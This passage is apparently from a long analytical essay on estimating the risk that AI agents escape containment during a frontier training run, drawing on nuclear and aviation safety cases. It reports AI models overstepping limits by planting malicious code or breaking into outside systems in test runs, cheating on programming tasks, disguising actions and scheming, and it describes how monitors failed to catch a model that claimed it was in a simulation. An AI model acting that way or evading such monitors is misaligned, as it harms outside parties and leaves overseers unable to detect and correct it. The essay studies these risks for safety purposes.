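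It is more useful to estimate separately how often agents have an open connection and how often they misuse one. Suppose agents misuse an open connection in 1 episode in 100,000. If staff leave the connection open for a day, agents will misuse it about seven times in that day's roughly 714,000 episodes. At least one misuse is nearly certain, so the chance of misuse during the whole run depends mostly on how often staff leave connections open, which they can look up in their records.

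The guess of 1 in 1,000 would then be right if staff leave the connection open in 1 run in 100, the monitor misses the first misuse 1 time in 10, and staff close the connection at the first alert. If staff end only the episode that triggered the alert, the monitor has about seven chances to miss a misuse and will miss at least one about half the time, which raises the probability to about 1 in 200.

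### When the model recognises the test

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated security exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or breaking into another party's system. The rate was 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

These rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work includes an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model also appeared to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. If models act harmfully only when no real person can be hurt, the rates greatly overstate the danger.

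Anthropic's study of the real incident gives reason to doubt this comforting explanation. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clues that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. According to Mowshowitz, the variant of Opus 4.8 that learned to cheat did so much less on impossible programming tasks when the researchers presented them as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often mentioned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. A rate from a test that the model recognises may therefore be too high or too low, and the exact interval around it covers only sampling error. In the example run, staff could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour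 in transcripts of ordinary training episodes. A large difference would show that the test rate is not a safe limit.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testing each task once and recording only whether the model passed doesn't show how likely it is to fail. A model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt, and a single attempt would almost certainly miss this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each request would produce the bad behaviour, even when that chance was tiny. They then forecast the highest chance for any request in a much larger set.

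The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If *p* is the highest chance to expect among *n* requests, the method assumes that for large *n*

−log *p* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants. The researchers estimated them by fitting a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

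An invented example for the training run shows why this matters. Suppose that the worst of 100 tasks has a 1 in a million chance of producing an escape attempt, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, those chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, and the formula implies that it will do so again with every tenfold increase in the number of tasks:

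| Different tasks | Chance of an escape attempt on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6 |

If staff tried each of the first 1,000 tasks once, they would very probably see no escape attempts. But the forecast for the full run is that at least one task would produce them regularly.

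Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results instead of only the extremes, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, while the extreme-value method did so 34% of the time.

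That is an improvement, but a forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as an upper limit. Some of the misses were also large, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten).

The forecast also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, so it had no results on such tasks to extrapolate from. And because the line is fitted to ten results, one unusual request can change its slope.

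This probability is also harder to estimate for agents. The researchers could usually calculate the chance of a particular answer directly from the model, without generating thousands of answers. An escape may take hundreds of actions and happen in many ways, so staff would have to run the whole episode repeatedly. Finding a 1 in a million chance on one task would take millions of episodes. Staff could instead measure the chance of an early step, such as the agent starting to scan the network, but they would then need evidence about how often that step leads to an escape. The last row of the table also extrapolates from 1,000 tasks to 10 million, which is further than the researchers tested.

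### Anthropic's formula

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic based its limit mainly on arguments about what its models are like. Leaving aside unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment, it divided the risk by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown severe misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if the conditions that trigger it are narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

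risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic then argued for a rating of each part:

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since it has already occurred | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Included with probability | Low |

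Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition, so the result depends entirely on the ratings. The ratings are words without strict definitions, and there is no rule for multiplying "low" by "somewhat low". Adding them is a little easier. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total can't be "very low", however small the other parts are. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic has retrospectively raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low", so if the original rating was meant as an upper limit, it was set too low.

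Most of the ratings depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none, which works only if misalignment would leave signs. Claim 1 also supports the rating for how much harm people would prevent. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to try many times to do serious damage, that some attempts would happen where monitors are watching, and that staff would notice at least one and stop the rest. A model that could hide its intentions would defeat both arguments, so Claim 1 being false would be a common-cause failure. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too.

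Invented numbers can show how much is at stake. Here harm is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes:

| Misalignment | If models cannot hide it | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.005 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002 | 0.2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.002 |
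| Total | 0.00017, or about 1 in 5,900 | 0.008, or 1 in 125 |

If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that models can hide misalignment, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.00017 + 0.1 × 0.008 ≈ 0.00095,

or about 1 in 1,050. More than four-fifths of that comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. Further work on the first column could achieve very little compared with better evidence for the claim.

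Anthropic cites as evidence tests in which its models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, omitting things from their written reasoning, disguising what they do, and choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and conceal its skill.

Earlier reports relied on similar claims about weaker models. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. By April 2026, Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview's deception capabilities did not invalidate its evidence, although earlier versions had in rare cases actively disguised their actions. Anthropic has to establish the claim again for each new model, and that may be getting harder. Axios reports that Anthropic is less confident in its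 assessment of the internal Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in capability.

A model may also escape notice without trying to hide. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, those that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led them to classify its behaviour as causing no real harm. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and a separate set that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

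### Asking experts for a number

When no test gives a usable rate, someone has to estimate the probability by judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials. It argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, people facing such decisions have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

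SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, has tried to make such judgements more systematic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of attacks in which criminals use AI. Each model divides an attack into steps and includes factors such as the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts look at an AI system's results on standard security tests, then estimate how much a system at that level would change each factor. SaferAI collected estimates from a Delphi panel of human experts and from language models playing the part of experts.

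The estimates come with ranges, which SaferAI combines by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is. An analyst who wants an upper limit can take the value that only 5% of results exceed.

The simulation's result is reliable only if its assumptions about how errors combine are sound. The developer originally multiplied three guesses to get an estimate of 1 in 500,000 for the stolen weights. Suppose each guess has a 95% range of a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the upper end of the range for the product is about 54 times the original estimate, or 1 in 9,300. If all three guesses are too low by a factor of ten because the experts share the same blind spot, the probability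 is 1 in 500.

People also disagree about how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of stolen weights at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The median is 1 in 5,000, but the average is about 1 in 235, almost entirely because of the last expert. A developer that reports only the median leaves out the one estimate that would change its decision. It should publish all five and find out whether the fifth expert knows of a way to steal the weights that the others have missed.

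Discussion doesn't reliably close gaps between forecasters' probability estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, debated the risk of human extinction for months. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

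SaferAI's approach suits misuse better than loss of control, because experts can start from records of the many cyberattacks criminals have carried out. For the example run, it would work best for questions close to people's experience, such as how long a night-shift engineer takes to believe an alert. Experts have much less evidence for estimating how often a new model will hide its intentions.

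### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that the developer nevertheless produces an argument, with tests and expert estimates behind it, that the worst credible scenario has a probability of 1 in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of the harm if the argument is sound. The probability that matters also includes the case in which it is flawed:

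P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case would be 1%, then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developer did further work and reduced its figure to 1 in 10 million, the total would barely change.

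A 1% chance of a flaw in the argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, and one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. An argument about a new AI model will probably have fewer expert readers than a paper in *Nature*, and it depends on theories of model behaviour that are only a few years old.

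The 1% figure, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to justify. A developer might start from how often similar runs have ended in an escape, then adjust for the severity of the scenario.

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider feared that it might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the collider was perfectly safe, no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly greater.

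If a flawed argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, it could have understated the risk by far more than it could have overstated it, because there is almost no room below that figure. For a moderate figure such as 30%, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk.

Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so no limit could be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a million. But the arguments must not share an assumption. If both depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 200 chance of being false, the total risk is still about 1 in 20,000.

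With one argument and a 1% chance that it is flawed, the developer in the example can't show that a scenario falls below the cut-off of 1 in 100,000 unless the risk would still be under 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. A second argument about the model's behaviour may not help much, since tests for misalignment and reviews of transcripts both depend on the model being unable to hide its intentions. An argument from the cap on outgoing traffic depends instead on the network equipment having the settings shown in the diagram, which an engineer can check on the morning of day 1.

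## How far safety cases for physical systems are a guide

In the 1950s, nuclear engineers had to estimate how bad an accident could be before anyone had run enough reactors to know. The developer in the example run faces much the same problem. AI companies that promise safety cases usually cite nuclear power and aviation as models, so it matters how accurate the early nuclear estimates were.

### The maximum credible accident

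A 1954 law allowed private firms in the United States to own nuclear reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting them and keeping them safe. Designs varied so much and experience was so limited that the AEC judged each application separately (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's expert advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

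The maximum credible accident gave that judgment some structure. Reviewers chose the worst accident they found believable, usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and calculated the radiation dose to people nearby. *The Commercial Demand is Born* describes how this calculation determined the size of the empty and thinly populated zones around a plant. Reviewers assumed that the containment building, the thick shell that forms the last barrier around the reactor, would hold, so they left out every accident in which it failed. According to Mounfield, the term "maximum credible accident" remained common until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, although its meaning varied with the type of reactor.

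In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory dropped the assumption that containment would hold. Congress was preparing a law on insurance for nuclear accidents and wanted to know what the worst one might cost. Brookhaven's study, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), considered a reactor whose cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed. The reactor produced 500 megawatts of heat, which is small by later standards. The AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident, and they suggested about 1 in a million per reactor per year. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes the AEC's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

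Congress asked for an update in 1964. The estimated harm rose because reactors had become larger, and estimates of the probability differed greatly. The table gives the results alongside those of a later study, WASH-1400. The death toll for 1965 comes from Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, and the harm for 1975 comes from the *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power.

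| Study | Deaths in the worst case | Property damage | Yearly probability per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | 3,400 | $7 billion | About 1 in a million |
| Unpublished update, 1965 | 45,000 | $17 billion | From 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| WASH-1400, 1975 | 3,300 promptly, and 45,000 later from cancer | $14 billion | About 1 in a billion |

In 1965, one contractor used sparse operating records to estimate odds of 1 in 500. Another estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's staff considered the numbers useless, and the agency did not release the update.

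### When the last barrier could melt

Until 1966 the AEC could argue that containment would protect the public whatever happened inside it. That year, experts reviewing two large new reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, realised that if cooling failed, the core might melt through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment as well. They called this the China syndrome. The physics was not new, but earlier reactors had been too small for it to matter.

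The AEC could demand either stronger containment or emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. One of its task forces favoured the cooling. An industry body said that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, objected that the industry was undervaluing "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the AEC could no longer claim that the worst accident would be harmless, only that it was very unlikely.

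Much then depended on probabilities that nobody could check. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, and its adviser Stephen Hanauer told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Westinghouse had built that reactor and, like the other three American manufacturers, had said that such a failure was not credible.

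### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate accident probabilities using fault trees. Hanauer supported the idea but was uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, WASH-1400, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year but concluded that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant.

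The summary presented the findings with far more certainty than the study did. In the summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, because there were no comparable figures for later deaths from other disasters. By CCNR's figures, this left out more than 90% of the deaths in the worst case.

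The NRC recounts that a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticized some "indefensible" calculations and the summary's "soothing tones". The committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the error ranges were much too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC partly disowned the study.

Two months later a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling started as designed, but operators, misled by their instruments, believed that the reactor held too much water and turned most of the cooling off. About half the core melted, though the containment held. No large pipe had broken, so planning for the maximum credible accident had not prepared anyone for this one. WASH-1400's estimate of the total risk was unreliable, but it had ranked the weaknesses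 well, finding that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks.

Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. The NRC says the accident led it to pay more attention to severe accidents and human factors. The study's reputation also recovered, and probabilistic assessment became routine. The lesson for the developer in the example is that its fault tree is likely to be more useful for deciding which barrier to fix than for estimating the probability of a disaster.

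### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant. Its owner, TEPCO, had planned for 5.7 metres. The water disabled 12 of the 13 generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three cores melted. Having 13 generators gave little protection because one tsunami could disable nearly all of them.

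In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Managers doubted the assumptions and did not consider the scenario credible enough to act on, so they commissioned more research and put off building defences. After the 2011 accident, regulators in several countries made plants keep portable pumps and generators for accidents beyond their design, whatever the cause. An AI developer can similarly prepare a way to cut a cluster's network and power that does not depend on which scenario has occurred.

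By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in three accidents. That is one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, or one melted core in 2,900. WASH-1400 had estimated one in 20,000. The comparison is imperfect because the study examined two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. No comparison was possible, however, until reactors had been operating for half a century.

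### Two limits from physics

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air, which would then spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that reacting nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the loss is larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and the loss was still larger at every temperature. The smallest ratio of loss to gain was 1.6, at a temperature far higher than any bomb then planned could reach.

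This argument covered every bomb design and every way of heating the air, so it needed no list of scenarios. Where the physicists were unsure of a value, they chose a pessimistic one. They still thought 1.6 was uncomfortably close and called for further work. They were right to be cautious, because calculations of this kind can leave something out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

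In 2008 a review group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, addressed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. Theory predicted that any such black hole would evaporate at once, and the group also had evidence that did not depend on this prediction. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth with energies at least as high as those in the collider. The group estimated that these collisions had already amounted to the equivalent of 100,000 collider programmes on Earth.

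By the rule of three, that record limits the chance of disaster to 3 in 100,000 per programme, which is little reassurance when the whole Earth is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark also pointed out in 2005 that people could only observe an Earth that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Another objection was that anything a cosmic ray created would be moving fast enough to fly through the planet, whereas the collider might create something slow enough to stay.

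Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered the last of these objections in 2008 with evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving objects. Astronomers can see that these stars have survived for very long periods. People would still exist to notice if such stars were missing, so this evidence also largely avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's problem. The case for the collider was strong because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, under harsher conditions, and because the evidence from stars shared no assumptions with the theory of evaporation.

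### What carries over to a training run

The number of processors and the cap on outgoing traffic limit any model, however it behaves, much as the energy balance limits a physical system. But nobody has a formula that converts computing power into the ability to escape from a sandbox, and no comparable events have already occurred in nature to provide evidence about the risk.

OpenAI has proposed a rough substitute. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second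 limitation is serious for an RL run, where much of the improvement may come from better reasoning, so the model in the example could become much better at escaping between day 1 and day 14 with little change in its perplexity.

Reactors keep the same design for decades, so a valve's record in one year is good evidence of how it will perform in the next. In a training run, the network equipment and sandbox software may be equally stable, but the model changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring it. Because past records are a weaker guide for AI developers, their position is closer to that of the US Atomic Energy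 Commission in 1956 than to that of a modern nuclear regulator, although the commission's reactors did not change design while they were running.

By Beck's standard, barriers should differ in nature. OpenAI now uses sandboxes, virtual machines that separate each job from the underlying computer, and perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These three layers are separate, but all depend on software and settings, so they differ less than a cooling pump differs from a concrete shell. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which makes the layers more independent.

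The monitors are a harder case because they may not be independent of the model. Help Net Security describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model resembles the one it is guarding against, both may have the same blind spots. Containment buildings also seemed independent of the reactor core until cores grew large enough to melt through them. A developer should therefore recheck after every large gain in capability that each barrier still works when the others fail.

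The analogy with physical systems holds better for failure records than AI researchers sometimes suggest. Before Three Mile Island, Rasmussen's team had no melted core in a large commercial reactor to study, but it had data on pumps, valves and relays. A developer can likewise measure how often network settings are wrong, passwords are left exposed, monitors go down and staff respond slowly to alerts, and put those rates into a fault tree, but it has no comparable record of models that hide their intentions.

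The analogy is weakest on the last point, which is whether the hazard responds to the barriers. Molten fuel does not search for the thinnest part of the floor. Suppose that a network has 20 places where code might get out, each with a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw. A fault that strikes one place at random gets out 1% of the time. Agents that try every place find at least one flaw with a probability of

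1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse by rewarding the attempts that succeed. Safety engineers have long experience with people, who also respond to barriers, as when staff mute an alarm that keeps interrupting them, but much less with a hazard that makes 500 new attempts a minute. Still, several of the 2026 incidents began with a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and ordinary safety engineering is well suited to preventing such mistakes.

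### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can also fail in the industries it comes from. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft must be safe after 30 years of successful flying. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct, and Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the crash.

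Nancy Leveson, one of the two engineers behind the STPA handbook, thinks the form itself encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people whose job is to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She proposes that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

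The computer scientists John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield accept that confirmation bias is a danger but think a better kind of safety case can counter it. In their *Assurance 2.0* (2020), writers record "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and deal with each one openly. Reviewers can also build a case against the system. The argument is good enough when no remaining doubt would change the decision. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, had already developed a similar method in which confidence comes only from eliminating doubts. Defenders of safety cases also point out that a regulator who approves a system for following the rules is relying on an argument that the rules are sufficient, and nobody can criticise that argument until someone writes it down.

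In the example run, one claim would be that no code can leave through the scoring service. An obvious defeater is that somebody may have opened the service's connection for a grading script. Staff could address this by checking the setting before each day's training and blocking changes between checks.

The reply to Leveson is more persuasive about the form of a safety case than about the people who write it. The defence company QinetiQ was the outside adviser on the Nimrod case, and its job included checking the work, but it signed off anyway. If the people who list the defeaters all want the run to start on schedule, they will probably list the ones they can already answer. The developer needs at least one reviewer who loses nothing if the run is delayed.

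### What AI researchers borrowed

The idea of safety cases for advanced AI took shape in 2024, largely in the paper by Buhl and colleagues and an earlier one by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. Clymer and colleagues modelled their procedure on a traditional engineering method that goes through a system's parts and asks how each could fail. They also sorted the possible arguments into four types, which can be applied to the example run:

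- Inability: the agents could not cause a catastrophe even with an open connection and no monitor.
- Control: they might be able to, but the sandbox, the perimeter and the monitor stop them.
- Trustworthiness: they could get past the barriers, but they reliably behave as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy judge that the run is safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved. The attack on Hugging Face makes an inability argument hard to sustain for a frontier run full of security tasks, so the developer in the example has to rely mainly on control. A trustworthiness argument has to cover rare inputs that testing missed and conditions that differ from the tests. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

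As an illustration, they suggest that the chance of a catastrophe during a deployment might have to be below 0.1%. That is 100 times the developer's cut-off of 1 in 100,000 per run. In the late 1960s, the AEC's informal goal was 1 in a million for a major accident and 1 in 10 million for each type of major accident. These figures cover different periods and harms, so they are not strictly comparable, but 0.1% would be a very loose standard for anything that kills thousands of people.

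Safety engineers have objected that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, note that in aviation or nuclear power a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. In much of the AI literature, researchers argue only that a finished model is safe to deploy because testers could not find a serious problem with it. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights only help confirm that safety. The criticism applies directly to training runs, where the choice of tasks, scoring rules and network design does more for safety than a test at the end could.

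They also find claims supported by evidence with no argument connecting the two. In the example run, "the red team failed to escape" would not by itself support "the agents cannot escape". The developer would have to add that the agents are no more capable than the red team.

Feakins and colleagues' criticism of risk cases is weaker. Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators read a "risk case", an argument against the system, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But "risk case" was Haddon-Cave's new name for a shorter and more honest safety case. Clymer and colleagues use the term for something like the prosecution's case in court, which is close to what Rushby and Bloomfield recommend. The ministry's decision not to adopt Haddon-Cave's name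 is little reason to leave out the argument against the system.

Feakins and colleagues also note that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm looks infinite. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding protection once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No cost is disproportionate when the harm is infinite, so the company could never stop. Someone would first have to do the hard part of putting a finite figure on the harm or setting a tolerable probability.

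As an example of reducing risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A 1% rate would still mean scheming in 100,000 of the example run's 10 million episodes. The tests were designed to provoke scheming, so ordinary training should produce far less, but a safety engineer would want to know how much less before accepting the remaining risk.

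*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, offers a more constructive version that assesses the whole system around a model. AI researchers agree with this to some extent. AISI calls its own template for an AI safety case a proof of concept, and says that a full one would also have to cover matters such as the organisation's safety culture and staff training.

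OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, contains early guidelines for RL runs and calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", a goal the company accepts it has not yet reached. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that the guidelines may not be enough but would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

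OpenAI's reason is good, but nuclear power was not as different as it implies, because the China syndrome was also a new danger that came with larger reactors. Engineers could calculate that danger from the heat of a larger core before anyone built one, and they found it while reviewing a construction permit, but nobody can yet calculate from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do. This uncertainty is a reason to repeat the safety argument at several points during the run, though it does little to justify accepting a weaker argument at the start.

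### Security engineering

Security engineers assume that somebody intelligent is trying to get in or out and knows how the defences work. The second assumption dates from 19th-century military codes. In the example run, the developer would pay a team to attack the sandbox, treat even one success as proof of a flaw whatever the average success rate, and assume that the agents have read the monitor's instructions. This approach suits an agent that searches for a way out far better than the failure rates used for valves do.

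It fits other scenarios less well. An agent that mistakes a real company for a practice target and attacks it is not trying to defeat anyone, and neither is an engineer who sleeps through an alert. For those cases, the developer would learn more from the Three Mile Island accident. It makes sense to use safety methods for the mistakes and to treat the theft of the weights as a security problem. Combining both in one document may be awkward, since engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases separate, and Feakins and colleagues cite work on the practical difficulties of moving from one to the other.

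Security engineering also has a poor record of estimating probabilities. Certificates under the Common Criteria, the main international standard for secure products, record how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, but not the chance of a break-in. Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) reviewed 90 papers on measuring security and found little evidence that the proposed measures worked in practice. Attackers respond to what defenders do, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

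Security engineers can sometimes measure the effort an attack takes. An American safe with a TL-30 rating has withstood 30 minutes of attack by experts with common tools, so its owner knows how quickly the guards must arrive. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and several colleagues proposed a similar rating for computer systems, based on how much effort an attacker puts in before a breach rather than how much time passes.

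Suppose that a red team of agents as capable as the model in training spends 20,000 agent-hours trying to escape, and fails. If agents in the run spend 1% of their 672,000 hours on the same thing, the formula for predicting the future from a clean record gives

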